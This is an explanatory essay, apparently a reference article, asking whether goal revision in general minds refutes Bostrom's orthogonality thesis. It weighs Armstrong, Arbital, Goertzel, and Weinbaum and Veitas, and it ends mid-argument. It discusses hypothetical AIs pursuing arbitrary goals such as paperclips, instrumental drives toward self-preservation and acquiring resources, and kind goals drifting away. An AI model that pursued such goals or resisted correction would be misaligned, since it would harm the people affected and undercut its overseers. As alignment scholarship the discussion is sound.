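# Does goal revision in general minds refute the orthogonality thesis?

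## What the orthogonality thesis says and why goal revision seems to threaten it

The orthogonality thesis is, roughly, the claim that an agent of almost any degree of intelligence could have almost any goal. A machine far more intelligent than any human might therefore devote itself to something that people find pointless or horrible. The philosopher Nick Bostrom named the thesis in *The Superintelligent Will* (2012), and it has since served as a premise in arguments that advanced artificial intelligence (AI) could be dangerous. Its main use is to counter the inference that a system will want good things because it is very intelligent.

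Some critics object that general minds, meaning minds that can deal with problems of any kind, change their goals over time. Children come to care about other things as they grow up, and on this view a mind clever enough to turn a planet into paperclips would have lost interest in paperclips long before doing so. If so, intelligence and goals do not vary independently. How far the objection succeeds depends on what Bostrom claimed and on what counts as a change of goal.

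### Bostrom's statement

Bostrom claims that "more or less any level of intelligence" could, in principle, go together with "more or less any final goal". He describes intelligence and final goals as "orthogonal axes along which possible agents can freely vary". Orthogonal axes are at right angles, as on a graph. If one axis is intelligence and the other is final goals, every point on the graph represents an agent that could exist.

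The claim is about *possible* agents, a much larger class than the agents anyone has met or is likely to build. Bostrom pictures a space of all possible minds in which humans form one small, tight cluster. The political theorist Hannah Arendt and the comedian Benny Hill seem very different, yet their brains were nearly identical. Even an extraterrestrial would presumably have evolved, so we could guess that it cared about food, injury or its young. An artificial mind need not care about any of these. Its only fundamental goal might be to count the grains of sand on the island of Boracay, calculate the digits of pi forever, or maximise the number of paperclips in the part of the universe it can affect.

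"In principle" means logically possible. In a footnote, Bostrom warns that giving a superintelligent agent some chosen goal might still be hard in practice, even for people who knew how to build the intelligence. Arbital's *Orthogonality Thesis*, an entry in an online reference work on AI alignment, states the thesis as the claim that the space of possible designs contains at least one agent with the intelligence and the goal in question. The thesis can therefore be true even if a particular design cannot hold a particular goal.

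The words "more or less" allow for exceptions, and Bostrom mentions a few. A very unintelligent system may lack the memory for a very complicated goal. A goal has to play a part in an agent's decisions before it counts as the agent's own, and that takes processing power. A mind that could rewrite itself and urgently wanted to be stupid might not stay intelligent for long. Another exception, given on Arbital, is a goal that no agent could pursue, such as making the number of apples on a table both even and odd.

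Bostrom called these exceptions "weak" constraints in 2012 but dropped the adjective in his 2014 book *Superintelligence*, as *How Weak Is the Orthogonality Thesis?* (2014) points out. That essay says the exceptions defeat the thesis and don't just make it less precise, because vast ranges of goals cannot combine with vast ranges of intelligence, or could not last if they did. This seems too strong. The exceptions do defeat a version of the thesis that allows none, but Bostrom never held that version. His exceptions rule out goals that are too complicated for the agent and goals that would wreck the agent's own intelligence, and neither exception rules out a brilliant paperclip-maker. The essay's claim that some goals could not last is a more serious objection, because it concerns whether an agent can keep a goal and not just whether it can have one.

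A *final goal* is something an agent pursues for its own sake. An *instrumental goal* is something it pursues because doing so helps it achieve a final goal. For example, an agent whose final goal is to make paperclips might study metallurgy, earn money and be polite to its suppliers because these help it make paperclips. The orthogonality thesis covers only final goals. Bostrom expects agents with very different final goals to share many instrumental ones, such as staying in existence and acquiring resources, so two such agents could behave alike for a long time.

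Bostrom uses *intelligence* to mean "skill at prediction, planning, and means-ends reasoning in general". He deliberately leaves out broader standards of rationality and moral understanding, because this sense of the word is the one that helps predict what a system will do. The philosopher Derek Parfit imagined a man who cares about his future pain in the ordinary way unless it will fall on a Tuesday, and who would therefore choose agony next Tuesday over a mild ache on any other day. Parfit thought this preference irrational. Bostrom takes no side, since the man could still be an excellent planner and so count as intelligent in his sense. Similarly, there may be moral facts that would motivate any fully rational agent, but an agent unable to grasp them might still be very good at getting what it wants.

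### What counts as revising a goal

A woman driving to a wedding hears that the motorway has closed, so she catches a train instead. She has swapped one aim for another, but both were only means of getting to the wedding. Bostrom expects any intelligent agent to change its subgoals like this constantly as it gets new information.

A medical student may be sure that she wants to be a doctor, then find that she is miserable on the wards and happy in the laboratory, and conclude that she had wanted to find things out all along. She has changed her beliefs about her goals without changing the goals themselves. Bostrom suspects that much of the apparent drift in human values is of this sort, because people often do not know precisely what their final goals are.

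*Goal revision* is a change in an agent's final goals. Bostrom gives the example of someone who decides to have a child. When she decides, she may not much value the future child, or even like children, but she predicts that she will come to value this one for its own sake, and then she does. This is a revision because she now pursues something for its own sake that she did not pursue before. But the revision may have served a final goal she already had, such as becoming a person who cares about somebody in that way or living the life of a parent.

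These changes can be hard to tell apart from the outside. The medical student could also be described as someone who stopped wanting to heal people and started wanting to do research. This matters for the critics' case because plenty of everyday evidence that "people's goals change" only shows people changing their means, as when they switch between trains and motorways, or discovering what they already wanted. Only a change like the parent's challenges the orthogonality thesis.

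### Open-ended intelligence

The most radical version of the critics' view grew out of a theory by David Weinbaum and Viktoras Veitas, researchers at the Global Brain Institute in Brussels. *Open Ended Intelligence The individuation of Intelligent Agents* (Weinbaum and Veitas, 2015) starts from Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter's definition of intelligence as the ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments. The definition assumes an agent with a clear boundary that observes its environment, acts on it, and receives rewards according to how well its goal is being met. Weinbaum and Veitas object that this takes for granted nearly everything of interest, including the agent's boundary, environment, abilities and goal. They argue that having a goal means having a problem that somebody has already posed, while general intelligence begins earlier, with the forming of problems. Giving the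 agent one universal goal that covers all the others would not help, they add, because any step that served one part of that goal would set back another.

Weinbaum and Veitas instead propose *open-ended intelligence*, a process of self-organisation in which agents, their surroundings and their goals take shape together, with no goal given in advance. The idea comes from the philosophy of individuation, the study of how individual things come to be, and especially from the work of Gilbert Simondon and Gilles Deleuze. Weinbaum and Veitas's leading example is biological evolution. They think values emerge from the process, much as the price of a good in a large market emerges when buyers and sellers who begin far apart gradually settle near one figure. But most individuals, in their view, have a "fluid identity", which means they change little from one step to the next but may become radically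 different after many steps. In their theory, agents with a stable identity and stable values are special cases that are almost fixed or change very slowly.

In *Superintelligence* (2015), a long review of Bostrom's book of the same name, the AI researcher Ben Goertzel uses this theory to argue against Bostrom. He describes an open-ended intelligence as one that pursues goals but also revises them, invents new ones, and may suddenly abandon a goal it has cherished for years. His model is the growing child, since a ten-year-old is more than a toddler who has become better at getting what toddlers want. He argues that an AI that kept maximising its original goals no matter what would never develop in this sense. Weinbaum told him that competence and goals "co-evolve" and that no one can seriously decouple them.

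More recently, Heylighen (2026) argued in *The Evolutionary Origin of Values* that the thesis does not apply to large language models, because they absorb human values along with human knowledge from the texts they learn from. This argument concerns how a system first acquires its values, so it could be right even if such systems never revised their goals.

### Three claims under one name

Goertzel, Heylighen and Bostrom are not always talking about the same thing, because the word "orthogonality" has come to cover three different claims.

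Bostrom's own version of the orthogonality thesis is the *possibility thesis*, which many writers call weak orthogonality. On this version, for more or less any level of intelligence and any final goal, there is a possible agent that has both. A single coherent example, even an imaginary one, proves this for a given pairing.

*Strong orthogonality* is the claim that an agent pursuing a given goal need be no more complicated or less efficient than the goal itself requires. Arbital illustrates it with rich aliens who offer humanity a million dollars' worth of new wealth for every paperclip. People would have no special difficulty working out how to make a great many paperclips, and they would still remember to eat and do useful research in the meantime. If strong orthogonality is true, an agent that wanted paperclips for their own sake could make them at least as well as an equally intelligent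 agent that did it for the money. The claim would be false if the first agent needed some defect in self-reflection to keep it from noticing how pointless its goal was.

A *likelihood claim* is a claim about which pairings of intelligence and goals real development processes tend to produce. This is the only kind of claim that interests Goertzel. In *Muehlhauser-Goertzel Dialogue, Part 2* (Muehlhauser and Goertzel 2012), he debated Luke Muehlhauser, who then ran the Singularity Institute, a non-profit that studied the safety of advanced AI. Goertzel said of Bostrom's thesis: "It may be true, but who cares about possibility 'in principle'?" He proposed a rival, the Interdependency Thesis, which holds that levels of intelligence in the actual world correlate strongly with particular probability distributions over final goals. Three years later he added a joke that thermodynamics allows your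 head to reassemble itself as a three-headed robotic chicken with a passion for Chairman Mao, yet nobody worries about it. The joke fairly illustrates that some possibilities are too improbable to matter, but as an argument about AI it assumes the answer, because the dispute is about how improbable a superintelligence with a strange goal would be.

The name is easy to misread. Cooper (2022), in *A tale of 2.5 orthogonality theses*, observes that many people take "orthogonal" to mean "uncorrelated". On that reading, knowing how intelligent an agent is would not help you predict what it wants. Readers can then easily conclude that a superintelligent AI will almost certainly want something incompatible with human survival, because its goal would be a random draw from a vast range of possible goals. Bostrom's argument for the possibility thesis does not support this conclusion. Cooper ran two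 small polls in the effective altruism community, where concern about AI is common. In one, 14 of 16 people took the thesis to imply little or no relationship between intelligence and goals. In the other, which was worded differently, 10 of 13 chose an answer about theoretical possibility. A comment under the second poll had probably pointed people to that answer, so the polls show little more than that some people hold the statistical reading.

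Specialists have also stated the thesis loosely. Armstrong, in *General Purpose Intelligence*, introduces it as the idea that goals and intelligence levels "are independent of each other", but he defends the narrower claim that superintelligent agents with essentially arbitrary goals can exist. *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* (2025) gives a safer formulation, that there is no *intrinsic* relationship between the two, so success in training a very capable system does not guarantee that it has any particular final goal. Bostrom himself moves from possibility to likelihood when he says that an AI with a simple goal like counting sand would be easier to create than one with human-like values. As Cooper notes, this predicts a fairly strong pattern in the goals that AI systems will have.

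Suppose the critics are right that natural or typical general minds revise their final goals as they develop. This would threaten the three claims to different degrees. To refute the possibility thesis, the critics would have to show that no possible agent above some level of intelligence could have the strange goal. Weinbaum and Veitas make a more modest claim about fluid identities, which they find in "the majority of actual phenomena". To refute strong orthogonality, it would be enough to show that keeping a goal fixed makes an agent less competent. Likelihood claims are the most exposed, since they are about what usually happens, but the critics would still have to show that revision tends in some direction. A mind that gave up paperclips for staples would have revised its final goal, but its intelligence would be no better a guide to what it wanted than before.

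## The case that the thesis survives because one possible mind is enough

One example is enough to prove the possibility thesis for a given pairing, even if that example is rare, contrived or absurdly resource-intensive. This makes the thesis much easier to defend than it first sounds, and has also led people to ask whether it is worth defending.

### What a refutation would have to show

Most children who take up the violin give it up. But one woman of eighty who started at six and still plays is enough to disprove the claim that nobody keeps playing, however unusual she is. Showing that nobody *could* play the violin for life would require a reason that applied to everyone, such as an effect of ageing that always ruined the left hand.

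The orthogonality thesis is likewise about what could happen. Armstrong simplifies it by pointing out that it is always possible to make an agent stupider, so the only pairings in doubt are those with high intelligence. Let G stand for any feasible final goal and A for any possible agent. The thesis is then that for every G there is at least one A that is highly intelligent and has G. In logical notation, where ∀ means "for every" and ∃ means "there is at least one":

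∀G ∃A (A is highly intelligent and A has G)

To deny a statement of this form, you swap the two symbols and negate what follows:

∃G ∀A (if A is highly intelligent, A does not have G)

In other words, there is some feasible goal that no highly intelligent agent could have.

The critics, by contrast, observe that most general minds, or typical ones, revise their final goals as they develop. This observation and the orthogonality thesis can both be true, because "most" allows exceptions and the thesis requires only one exception per goal. Even if every mind so far had revised its goals, a mind that never did so might still be possible. Such a record would be evidence that something rules out a fixed goal, but the critics would still have to say what.

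The claim that no general mind could keep goal G does contradict the thesis if having a goal includes keeping it long enough to act on it. Armstrong's informal definition seems to include this. Under this definition, an agent has a goal if it reaches similar outcomes from very different starting positions, so an agent that ends up making ice cream whatever the circumstances has ice cream among its goals. A mind that wanted ice cream but lost interest before making any would not meet the definition.

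The order of the symbols matters too. The thesis is that for each goal, there is at least one possible agent that could pursue it. It doesn't require that a single agent could take on every goal, or that every kind of agent could. Eliezer Yudkowsky, the AI theorist behind the Arbital entry, stresses the words "there exists at least one possible agent". If someone proved that no creature with a human childhood could care about paperclips all its life, the paperclip-maker could still exist elsewhere in the space of possible minds.

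### From ideal agents to real ones

Armstrong gives the most detailed positive case, and begins by admitting that the thesis "taken literally, is false", because some goals refer to the agent's own intelligence. For example, an agent might want to prove a statement that a cleverer version of itself could never prove, so growing cleverer would defeat its goal. The logician Kurt Gödel showed how to construct such statements. Armstrong excludes goals like this, along with goals too unwieldy to use, such as one that takes five planets' worth of material to write down or twenty years to consult. He allows impossible goals, like disproving a basic rule of logic, because an agent can still try to achieve them. His restricted thesis is that highly intelligent agents can exist with more or less any final goal outside these two exclusions. He declines to argue that goals and intelligence can vary freely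 over time, so he makes no claim here about what would happen to an agent's goals as it grew more intelligent.

His first argument uses AIXI, a mathematical ideal that Marcus Hutter devised. AIXI receives a reward signal and chooses the actions that will bring it the most reward, and no other agent does better at this by more than a fixed margin. Armstrong observes that you can attach a reward to any goal you can measure. AIXI will pursue paperclips, poems or prime numbers if its reward depends on them, and its skill at planning is the same whichever reward you choose.

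AIXI supports the thesis only for goals about rewards and sensations. As Arbital points out, its goals concern only its own input, and it would be hard to rework the design so that they concerned, say, the amount of diamond in the world. An AIXI that got a reward whenever its camera detected a paperclip would get the same reward from a photograph of a paperclip taped over the lens. Arbital covers other goals with formulas for imaginary agents larger than their surroundings, which leave the choice of goal completely open.

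The second problem is that no computer could run AIXI, and even its computable variants need impossible amounts of computing power. Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, commented on the Arbital entry that the only robust argument for the thesis was that agents with unlimited computing power could probably have any goal. He noted that this does not establish anything about efficient agents, and he was not completely sure it was true even of unlimited ones.

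Armstrong tries to get from these ideal agents to real ones with a thought experiment. He imagines a super-agent like AIXI, with impossible resources and some goal G, that has to design an AI that could exist in our world and would achieve G there. Because the super-agent is so intelligent, it designs the most effective agent that the laws of physics allow. It doesn't matter that the super-agent itself is impossible, because the AI it designs could exist.

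Armstrong's argument is neat, but its claim that the designer would succeed comes close to assuming what he wants to prove. The designer can find such an agent only if one is possible. Suppose every efficient agent in our world had to care about something other than paperclips. A perfect designer that wanted paperclips would know this, and would settle for a mindless factory or for an intelligent agent that made paperclips in return for something else.

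What the thought experiment does well is to show how much someone who denies the thesis has to believe. By Armstrong's reckoning there must be a goal G for which all of the following hold:

1. No efficient algorithm with goal G could exist in the real world.
2. A being with goal G and unlimited intelligence, time and resources could not design one.
3. A human society that badly wanted to design one would fail, even with a million years, huge resources and great knowledge of AI.
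4. A rich human society that badly wanted to achieve G could not do it.
5. No alien society could do it either.
6. No pattern of reinforcement learning, which is training by reward, could produce an efficient agent with goal G.
7. No evolutionary or environmental pressure could produce one.

The later claims all follow from the first, and Armstrong lists them to show how strong the first is. He rules out moral scruples as a reason for failure in the third claim by imagining a powerful and truthful being that will destroy the society unless its members design the algorithm, and that promises never to use the algorithm.

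Armstrong finds the fourth claim especially hard to believe, given what we know of human nature. But it is also the least useful against goal revision, because a society that makes paperclips under threat of destruction wants to survive, and the paperclips are only an instrumental goal. Someone who thinks that no intelligent being could want paperclips for their own sake can still agree that frightened people would make a great many of them.

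The list also makes the thesis look harder to deny than it is, because the denier needs only one such goal out of all the feasible ones. But if only some obscure goal met all seven conditions, Bostrom's "more or less" would allow for it, and the paperclip-maker example would be unaffected. To seriously weaken the thesis, the critics need to show that there are whole classes of goals that no superintelligence could have. Armstrong discusses a practical version of this claim, which he calls "incompleteness", the view that there are large categories of goals that no superintelligence designed by humans could have. He concedes that this is more plausible than the view that all such systems would converge on a few goals, and that his arguments work less well against it.

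### Borrowed intelligence

Armstrong's other main argument, which does not need an impossible designer, starts with an *oracle*. In this literature, an oracle is a superintelligent AI that accurately answers people's questions about the world, such as what would happen if a government adopted some policy. Suppose somebody connects one to a second AI, which is only as intelligent as a person and has goal G. The second AI asks the oracle what each of its options would lead to and picks the one that best achieves G. Together, the two are a superintelligent system with goal G. So if no superintelligence could have some particular goal, either the oracle or the more ordinary AI that consults it must be impossible to build.

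Armstrong thinks the ordinary AI would be fairly easy to obtain. Humans have had an enormous range of goals, and an AI of human intelligence could have any of them. He uses threats to extend the range. If a gunman threatened you, you might file papers, walk dogs or put sharks into tanks. Your wish to do these things would come entirely from the gunman, and your intelligence would stay the same. A single machine could contain both the gunman and the victim. The gunman would be a program that counts paperclips and punishes the rest of the system when there are too few, and the victim would be a capable AI that wants above all to avoid punishment. The program could be quite stupid, since it would only have to check whether its goal was being met.

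Any superintelligence has to predict the consequences of its actions in order to choose among them, so it already has the skill that an oracle needs. This makes the possibility of oracles a smaller assumption than it may seem. Armstrong's opponents have to believe that only minds with certain goals can have this skill, and that a mind would lose it if its goals changed.

This seems to be Armstrong's strongest argument against the claim that goals must change as intelligence develops. When a child grows up, the same mind becomes more intelligent and comes to want new things. In the oracle system, the part with the goal doesn't become more intelligent. It relies on a separate part for its intelligence, so whatever it is about learning that makes people lose interest in their old goals can't affect it. A critic could reply that an AI of human intelligence might change its mind about G, as humans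 do about their goals. But picking the highest of several forecasts takes very little intelligence, so a much simpler component could do it, one no more likely than a thermostat to develop new goals.

Two machines wired together count as one agent on Armstrong's definition, because they would arrive at paperclips from many different starting points. Some critics might still object that they are two agents, but Weinbaum and Veitas could not easily do so, since they criticise other theories of intelligence for assuming that agents have clear boundaries. A better objection is that perhaps nobody can make an oracle without first growing a general mind, which would have its own interests and might not want to answer questions about paperclips. This may well be true of the methods people end up using, but to refute the thesis it would have to be true of every possible method.

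In one of Armstrong's stranger constructions, a superintelligent AI that loves humanity is promised something wonderful tomorrow if it works towards G today. It is switched off at the end of the day, and the next morning a fresh copy gets the same promise. No copy runs for long enough to develop. Anyone who says this could not work must hold that an algorithm can do certain things if it will keep running afterwards, but not if it will be switched off. Armstrong admits that such tricks may or may not work depending on the details, and a series of bribed copies is an odd example of an agent with a final goal. These constructions are useful mainly as a reminder of how many different arrangements someone must rule out to claim that no superintelligent mind could pursue G.

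### Whether the argument proves too much

Arbital has a much quicker argument, which is that the space of possible minds is huge. A description made of one million 0s and 1s can take 2^1,000,000 forms. If each form describes a mind, then each is a chance for "some mind has property P" to be true and "no mind has property P" to be false.

This argument would work just as well if P had nothing to do with goals, such as "believes that 2 + 2 = 5". Minds with that belief are surely possible, but the size of the space gives no reason to think that any of them are brilliant. The Arbital entry raises this objection and accepts that, for anyone who starts out doubtful, the size of the space supports only an "ultraweak" version of the thesis.

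Geraschenko (2016), in *I'm skeptical of Orthogonal*, made the same point with better examples. One was an agent with circular preferences, which prefers tea to coffee, coffee to cocoa and cocoa to tea. Another was that every whole number above 1 breaks down into primes in only one way, as 12 is 2 × 2 × 3. It would be foolish to conclude that some number must break down in two ways because there are infinitely many of them. Geraschenko expects that the space of minds also has a structure, and that someone may one day prove that great intelligence restricts an agent's goals. Yudkowsky replied that the argument from size was only meant to stop people from asking what "AIs" want, as though they were a single foreign tribe. He agreed that it would prove far too much if it were meant to establish the thesis by itself.

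So the thesis needs some relevant difference between wanting paperclips and believing that 2 + 2 = 5, and there does seem to be one. A mind that gets its sums wrong will order the wrong amount of steel, and its mistakes will spread to everything that depends on counting. An agent with circular preferences will pay a penny to trade tea for coffee, another to trade coffee for cocoa and another to trade cocoa for tea, and can repeat this until it has no money left. But wanting paperclips does not make any of a mind's predictions wrong. As Arbital puts it, facts about quarks do not include facts about which outcomes are better, so you can change how a mind ranks outcomes without changing how it predicts them. Researchers have also written down agent designs, though impractical ones, that let you choose the goal freely, but nobody has an otherwise effective design that lets you choose what 2 +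 2 equals.

*Orthogonality*, part of the online supplement to Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, has an argument like the one about aliens who pay for paperclips. Its example is a person who must sell tiny titanium cubes to feed a family. This person may find the cubes boring, but will not leave for more meaningful work unless it pays equally well. A mind with a reason to make cubes can therefore have all the knowledge and do all the planning that making them requires. Another possible mind does the same calculations and acts on them directly, without needing to feed a family or earn money. That mind might get full marks in an ethics exam, because it could work out which action was the most moral, but it would not choose its actions on that basis.

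This is a good answer to the charge of proving too much, since the argument would fail if you replaced the cubes with bad arithmetic. It shows that a mind that can already plan well could use its planning for cubes. A critic could still ask whether a mind could have learned to plan that well while caring only about cubes, which the argument does not address.

Geraschenko also objected that the thesis is either doubtful or empty, depending on what counts as a goal. If the possible goals are those we cannot yet rule out, the thesis is probably false, because we will learn to rule out more. If they are whatever goals powerful minds can have, the thesis is only that powerful minds can have the goals they can have. Armstrong's version has content because he lists his exclusions in advance, so it could turn out false if someone found a large new class of exclusions.

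A more general worry concerns the burden of proof. Armstrong calls the seven claims on his list extraordinarily strong, as if possibility were the natural assumption and only impossibility needed an argument. Philosophers often reason like this, and *The Possibility Bias is not Justified* (2025) quotes several who treat something as possible unless there is a reason to think otherwise. It argues that this habit has no good basis and that a claim of possibility needs at least as much support as a claim of impossibility. If so, this weakens Armstrong's designer argument more than his oracle argument, because we have to trust that the designer would succeed, whereas for the oracle he explains which parts to connect and what each would do.

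The size of the space of possible minds also weighs against the common assumption that AIs will have stable goals. The same reasoning that shows a brilliant paperclip-maker is possible shows that equally brilliant minds could have goals that drift at random, goals that other people can reset, or no goals at all. A commenter makes this point under *Contra Nora Belrose on Orthogonality Thesis Being Trivial*, a blog post defending the thesis, and complains that people take the thesis to mean that AIs will have goals and that those goals will be stable. Armstrong explicitly assumes that his agents have goals, but the possibility thesis doesn't imply that goals are stable. It allows for Weinbaum and Veitas's fluid minds as well as Bostrom's sand-counting AI.

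### Whether so weak a claim is worth making

Goertzel joked about this weakness with his three-headed robotic chicken, but he also had more specific objections. He doubts that there is one sensible scale of "levels" of intelligence, and suggests that some kinds of intelligence might suit some goals and be terrible at pursuing others. He also points out that nobody will pick an AI at random from the space of all possible minds. People will build, use and teach it, and its later development will start from there.

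We can answer the complaint about levels of intelligence with Armstrong's definition, which counts an AI as superhuman if it outdoes the best human at all or nearly all tasks, including research, writing novels and running companies. It would be hard to call such a system unintelligent just because another mind had different strengths. But Goertzel wants to know which goals are likely, and he is right that we can't learn that from the possibility thesis.

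Other critics think the weakness of the thesis makes it easy to misuse. Geraschenko worries that people switch between a version that is true but useless, when they have to defend it, and one that is useful but implausible, when they want it to support something. *A tale of 2.5 orthogonality theses* calls this a motte-and-bailey argument. The motte, which is easy to defend, is the claim that almost any motive could in theory go with high intelligence, so AI will not necessarily be benign. The bailey, which people want to rely on, is the claim that there is a substantial chance of AI turning out unfriendly. The paper describes the second claim as plausible, but it needs its own arguments.

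Goertzel identifies where the case for alarm switches from possibility to probability. He reduces the case to three steps and writes the second as "It is [possible/highly probable]" that the powerful AIs we create will be indifferent to humans. He accepts that this is possible. He says staff at the Singularity Institute used to argue vehemently that it was highly probable, often by saying that a random mind would almost certainly not care about people.

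*A tale of 2.5 orthogonality theses* blames the language of the two papers that made the thesis famous, and that criticism has some basis in Armstrong's paper. His first example is a survey of scientists, from the humanitarian Darwin and the vindictive Newton to Ted Kaczynski, the mathematician who posted bombs to strangers. This is evidence about how often intelligence and good character go together in humans, which is a question of likelihood. Armstrong later says that high intelligence puts "extremely little constraint" on an agent's final goals. He seems to mean that it rules out very few goals, but a reader could easily think he means that it makes no goal much more likely than any other.

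Both papers also contain plain warnings against the stronger reading. Besides the footnote that limits the thesis to logical possibility, Bostrom has a section on how to predict what a superintelligence will want. If its designers are competent, we can expect it to have the goal they gave it. If they made it by copying a human brain, it may inherit that person's motives. These suggestions would be pointless if Bostrom believed that an AI's goal was a random draw. Armstrong says in a short section that the thesis's relevance to people who build AI is mostly "limited to a warning" that intelligence alone does not guarantee good goals. He expects a particular team to aim at a narrow range of goals using particular methods, which is very close to what Goertzel says. So the charge is fairer to some of the people who have quoted these papers than to the papers themselves.

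A reader of an earlier draft objected that AI researchers would grant the possibility and add that their own approach would probably turn out benevolent. Armstrong replied that the paper was a first step, aimed more at philosophers. He had specific opponents in mind. One treats the philosopher Alan Gewirth's argument as a serious starting point. Gewirth argued that every agent must respect the freedom and well-being of all others to be consistent. Another opponent holds that any AI that begins with a few mild constraints will be drawn to certain moralities. Arbital gives another example of this kind of view, that an AI built to make paperclips would think the goal over, find it stupid and decide to value all sapient life instead.

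One possible counterexample is enough to refute claims like these. *Contra Nora Belrose on Orthogonality Thesis Being Trivial* replies to an AI researcher who had called the thesis trivial, false or meaningless. Its best example of someone who needed the thesis is Yudkowsky, now the thesis's best-known defender. In his early writing, he argued for building a superintelligence quickly because it would work out the meaning of life and then achieve it. That argument doesn't rule out the possibility that "the meaning of life" is whatever the machine ends up pursuing, which might be paperclips. Yudkowsky later changed his mind, but the thesis is hard to call trivial when he had once made plans that ignored it.

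Commenters on the same post reply that the thesis is compatible with any probability of disaster from zero to one, so people who have already stopped believing that intelligence guarantees goodness learn nothing more from it. This seems right. The thesis refutes the view that a good outcome is certain, but not Goertzel's view that a bad one is not especially likely.

### What each side has to add

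Concluding that advanced AI is dangerous therefore requires another premise, about how people will actually make it. Arbital describes a modest one called implementation dependence, which holds that the methods available to humans are varied enough to produce both AIs that share our values and AIs that do not. This goes beyond bare possibility because it concerns what people could really build, but it does not give the odds of either outcome. If Anyone Builds It says that the thesis does not establish how hard any goal is to instil, and argues separately that current training methods favour strange goals that nobody intended. The book's case for danger rests mostly on that separate argument, which a reader could reject while accepting everything it says about titanium cubes.

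A second extra premise, which goal revision can weaken, is that the dangerous goal lasts. In the discussion under *Orthogonality is expensive*, one participant describes a common story in which a fairly stupid AI with a silly goal becomes vastly more intelligent and keeps that goal. They suggest that becoming so intelligent might require an AI to give up some of its original goals, or that only AIs with certain goals would manage it. If the suggestion is right, the story fails even though every pairing of goal and intelligence remains possible.

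But people who find goal revision reassuring also need an extra premise. An AI that switched from wanting paperclips to wanting staples would reassure no one, so they must assume that an AI's goals would change into something good for us, and before the AI had done much harm. The supplement to Yudkowsky and Soares's book has a dialogue between two intelligent birds whose species cares deeply about having the correct number of stones in a nest. One is sure that aliens, given enough time to reflect, would come to care about this too. The other can imagine aliens wanting to grow and take on new goals, but asks, "why would they pick those exact changes to make?"

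Revision could also remove good goals. In his comments on the Arbital entry, Christiano thought that most of the plausible ways for the thesis to fail would be bad news, perhaps very bad. Human values seemed to him much likelier than paperclips to be a goal that powerful minds could not hold efficiently. In that case, a kind AI might have more trouble staying kind than a paperclip-maker would have continuing to pursue paperclips.

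Goertzel tends to agree with Bostrom and Yudkowsky that an AI that starts with human-friendly goals and can modify itself will probably end up with different ones. So his relative optimism also depends on the claim that artificial minds will not be random, because humans will have engineered and taught them, and that their descendants will not be random either. That may be true, but it is a claim about upbringing. If a good upbringing gives an AI good goals, an AI that never revised them would be at least as reassuring.

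## The case that goals and intelligence cannot be separated

Armstrong argues for the possibility thesis by starting with a goal and then looking for a mind that could pursue it. Weinbaum and Veitas think this order is backwards. In their view, intelligence produces goals, among other things, so a theory that begins with an agent and its goal leaves out the most important part.

### What has to come before a goal

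In the usual model of intelligence, an agent acts on its environment and receives rewards from it. Weinbaum and Veitas point out that rewards don't really come from the environment. A river full of salmon is rewarding to a bear but not to a moose, because the reward depends on what the animal wants. Reward therefore presupposes a goal.

Having a goal also presupposes that the agent can tell things apart. A bear that wants salmon must already distinguish fish from water, and itself from both. Weinbaum and Veitas call the defining of a goal a "symmetry-breaking event", a term from physics for events such as a pencil balanced on its point falling one way rather than another. Until there is a goal, no state of the world is better than any other, and defining one gives the agent a perspective from which some states are worth seeking. They argue that such a perspective can form gradually and that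 forming it takes a kind of intelligence that the usual definition leaves out.

A programmer can supply all of this in advance, as when a chess program comes with a board, a list of legal moves and the goal of checkmate. But Weinbaum and Veitas could reply that the programmer has then done much of the intelligent work. They say that some evolutionary process must lie behind every agent, because agents do not appear ready-made.

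This raises the puzzle of how the process could start, since learning seems to require a learner. David Hume derived all knowledge from experience, which assumes that somebody is there to have the experience. Immanuel Kant replied that the mind must bring categories such as space and time to experience, but this leaves the origin of the categories unexplained. Weinbaum and Veitas, following Deleuze, start with neither a subject nor objects and ask how both could form together. They ask what it means to become intelligent rather than to be intelligent.

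### How agents and values take shape together

They call the process *sense-making*. In their account, it starts with a large population of simple elements that affect one another, as neurons do. Some elements happen to affect each other more than they affect the rest, so loose clusters form. If elements that already interact strongly come to interact more often, the clusters become more distinct. Eventually the processes in a cluster may sustain one another, as an animal's heart and lungs do. The cluster then has an inside and an outside, and events outside can help or harm it.

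In the enactive approach, a school of cognitive science that Weinbaum and Veitas draw on, a living system's basic value is to preserve its own identity. Weinbaum and Veitas disagree, because this would put one value in place before the intelligence that is supposed to produce values. They think that a system's early stages contain only "proto-values", which often conflict. Some of these settle into values that the system actively keeps steady, such as an animal's body temperature. On this view, a system's identity is the set of things it keeps steady, so its values and its identity define each other.

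Weinbaum and Veitas also sketch a measure of open-ended intelligence that makes no reference to goals. One part of it is *integration*, the amount by which the elements' separate uncertainties add up to more than the uncertainty of the whole group:

I(P) = Σ H(pᵢ) − H(P)

P is the group, each pᵢ is an element, and H is entropy, which measures uncertainty in bits. Suppose the elements are two switches, each on half the time, so each has one bit of uncertainty. If they are independent, the pair has two bits and the integration is 0. If they always match, the pair has one bit and the integration is 1. The other part of the measure is *operational complexity*, which is meant to reflect how many distinct behaviours the group has. The group's intelligence at a given time is a function of integration and operational complexity, but Weinbaum and Veitas don't specify the function.

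This sketch is too rough to settle the dispute. Weinbaum and Veitas write that completely independent elements have the highest operational complexity, but their formula adds up the information that parts of the group share with the rest, which is zero for independent elements. They also list better measures among the open problems. The measure also leaves out goals, so a paperclip-maker with a rich and well-integrated brain would not score lower for keeping its goal.

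The account of sense-making is more persuasive, but it explains only how goals arise. A goal could arise through a long, creative process and then never change.

### From growing children to every possible mind

Weinbaum drew a stronger conclusion when Goertzel asked him about Bostrom after a conference talk in 2015. He called the orthogonality thesis "a deeply flawed understanding of the nature of intelligence", because competence and goals "co-evolve and co-determine each other". If so, an agent's goals and abilities each help to explain the other. In the same reply, though, Weinbaum said that people could violently force future intelligent agents to follow "rigidly defined goals", as slave societies had done to humans, and he agreed that this would be very dangerous. It is hard to see how this could be a danger if an intelligent agent could not have rigid goals.

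Goertzel's example of co-evolution is the child "becoming interested in fundamentally different things" as it grows. This happens when genes that take effect only at a certain stage of growth interact with the outside world. Other people teach the child according to what it already seems to know, and the child meets harder problems as it becomes able to notice them. Goertzel complains that Yudkowsky's ideal AI could never discover that it had chosen its goals out of a "disappointingly limited understanding of the world".

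Goertzel is surely right about children, but his explanation makes them a risky guide to other minds. If a teenager's new interests depend partly on genes that switch on at puberty, a mind without those genes might learn just as much and never acquire those interests.

To refute the possibility thesis, the argument from open-ended intelligence would have to go something like this:

1. Every generally intelligent mind must be able to form new problems, as well as solve the ones it has.
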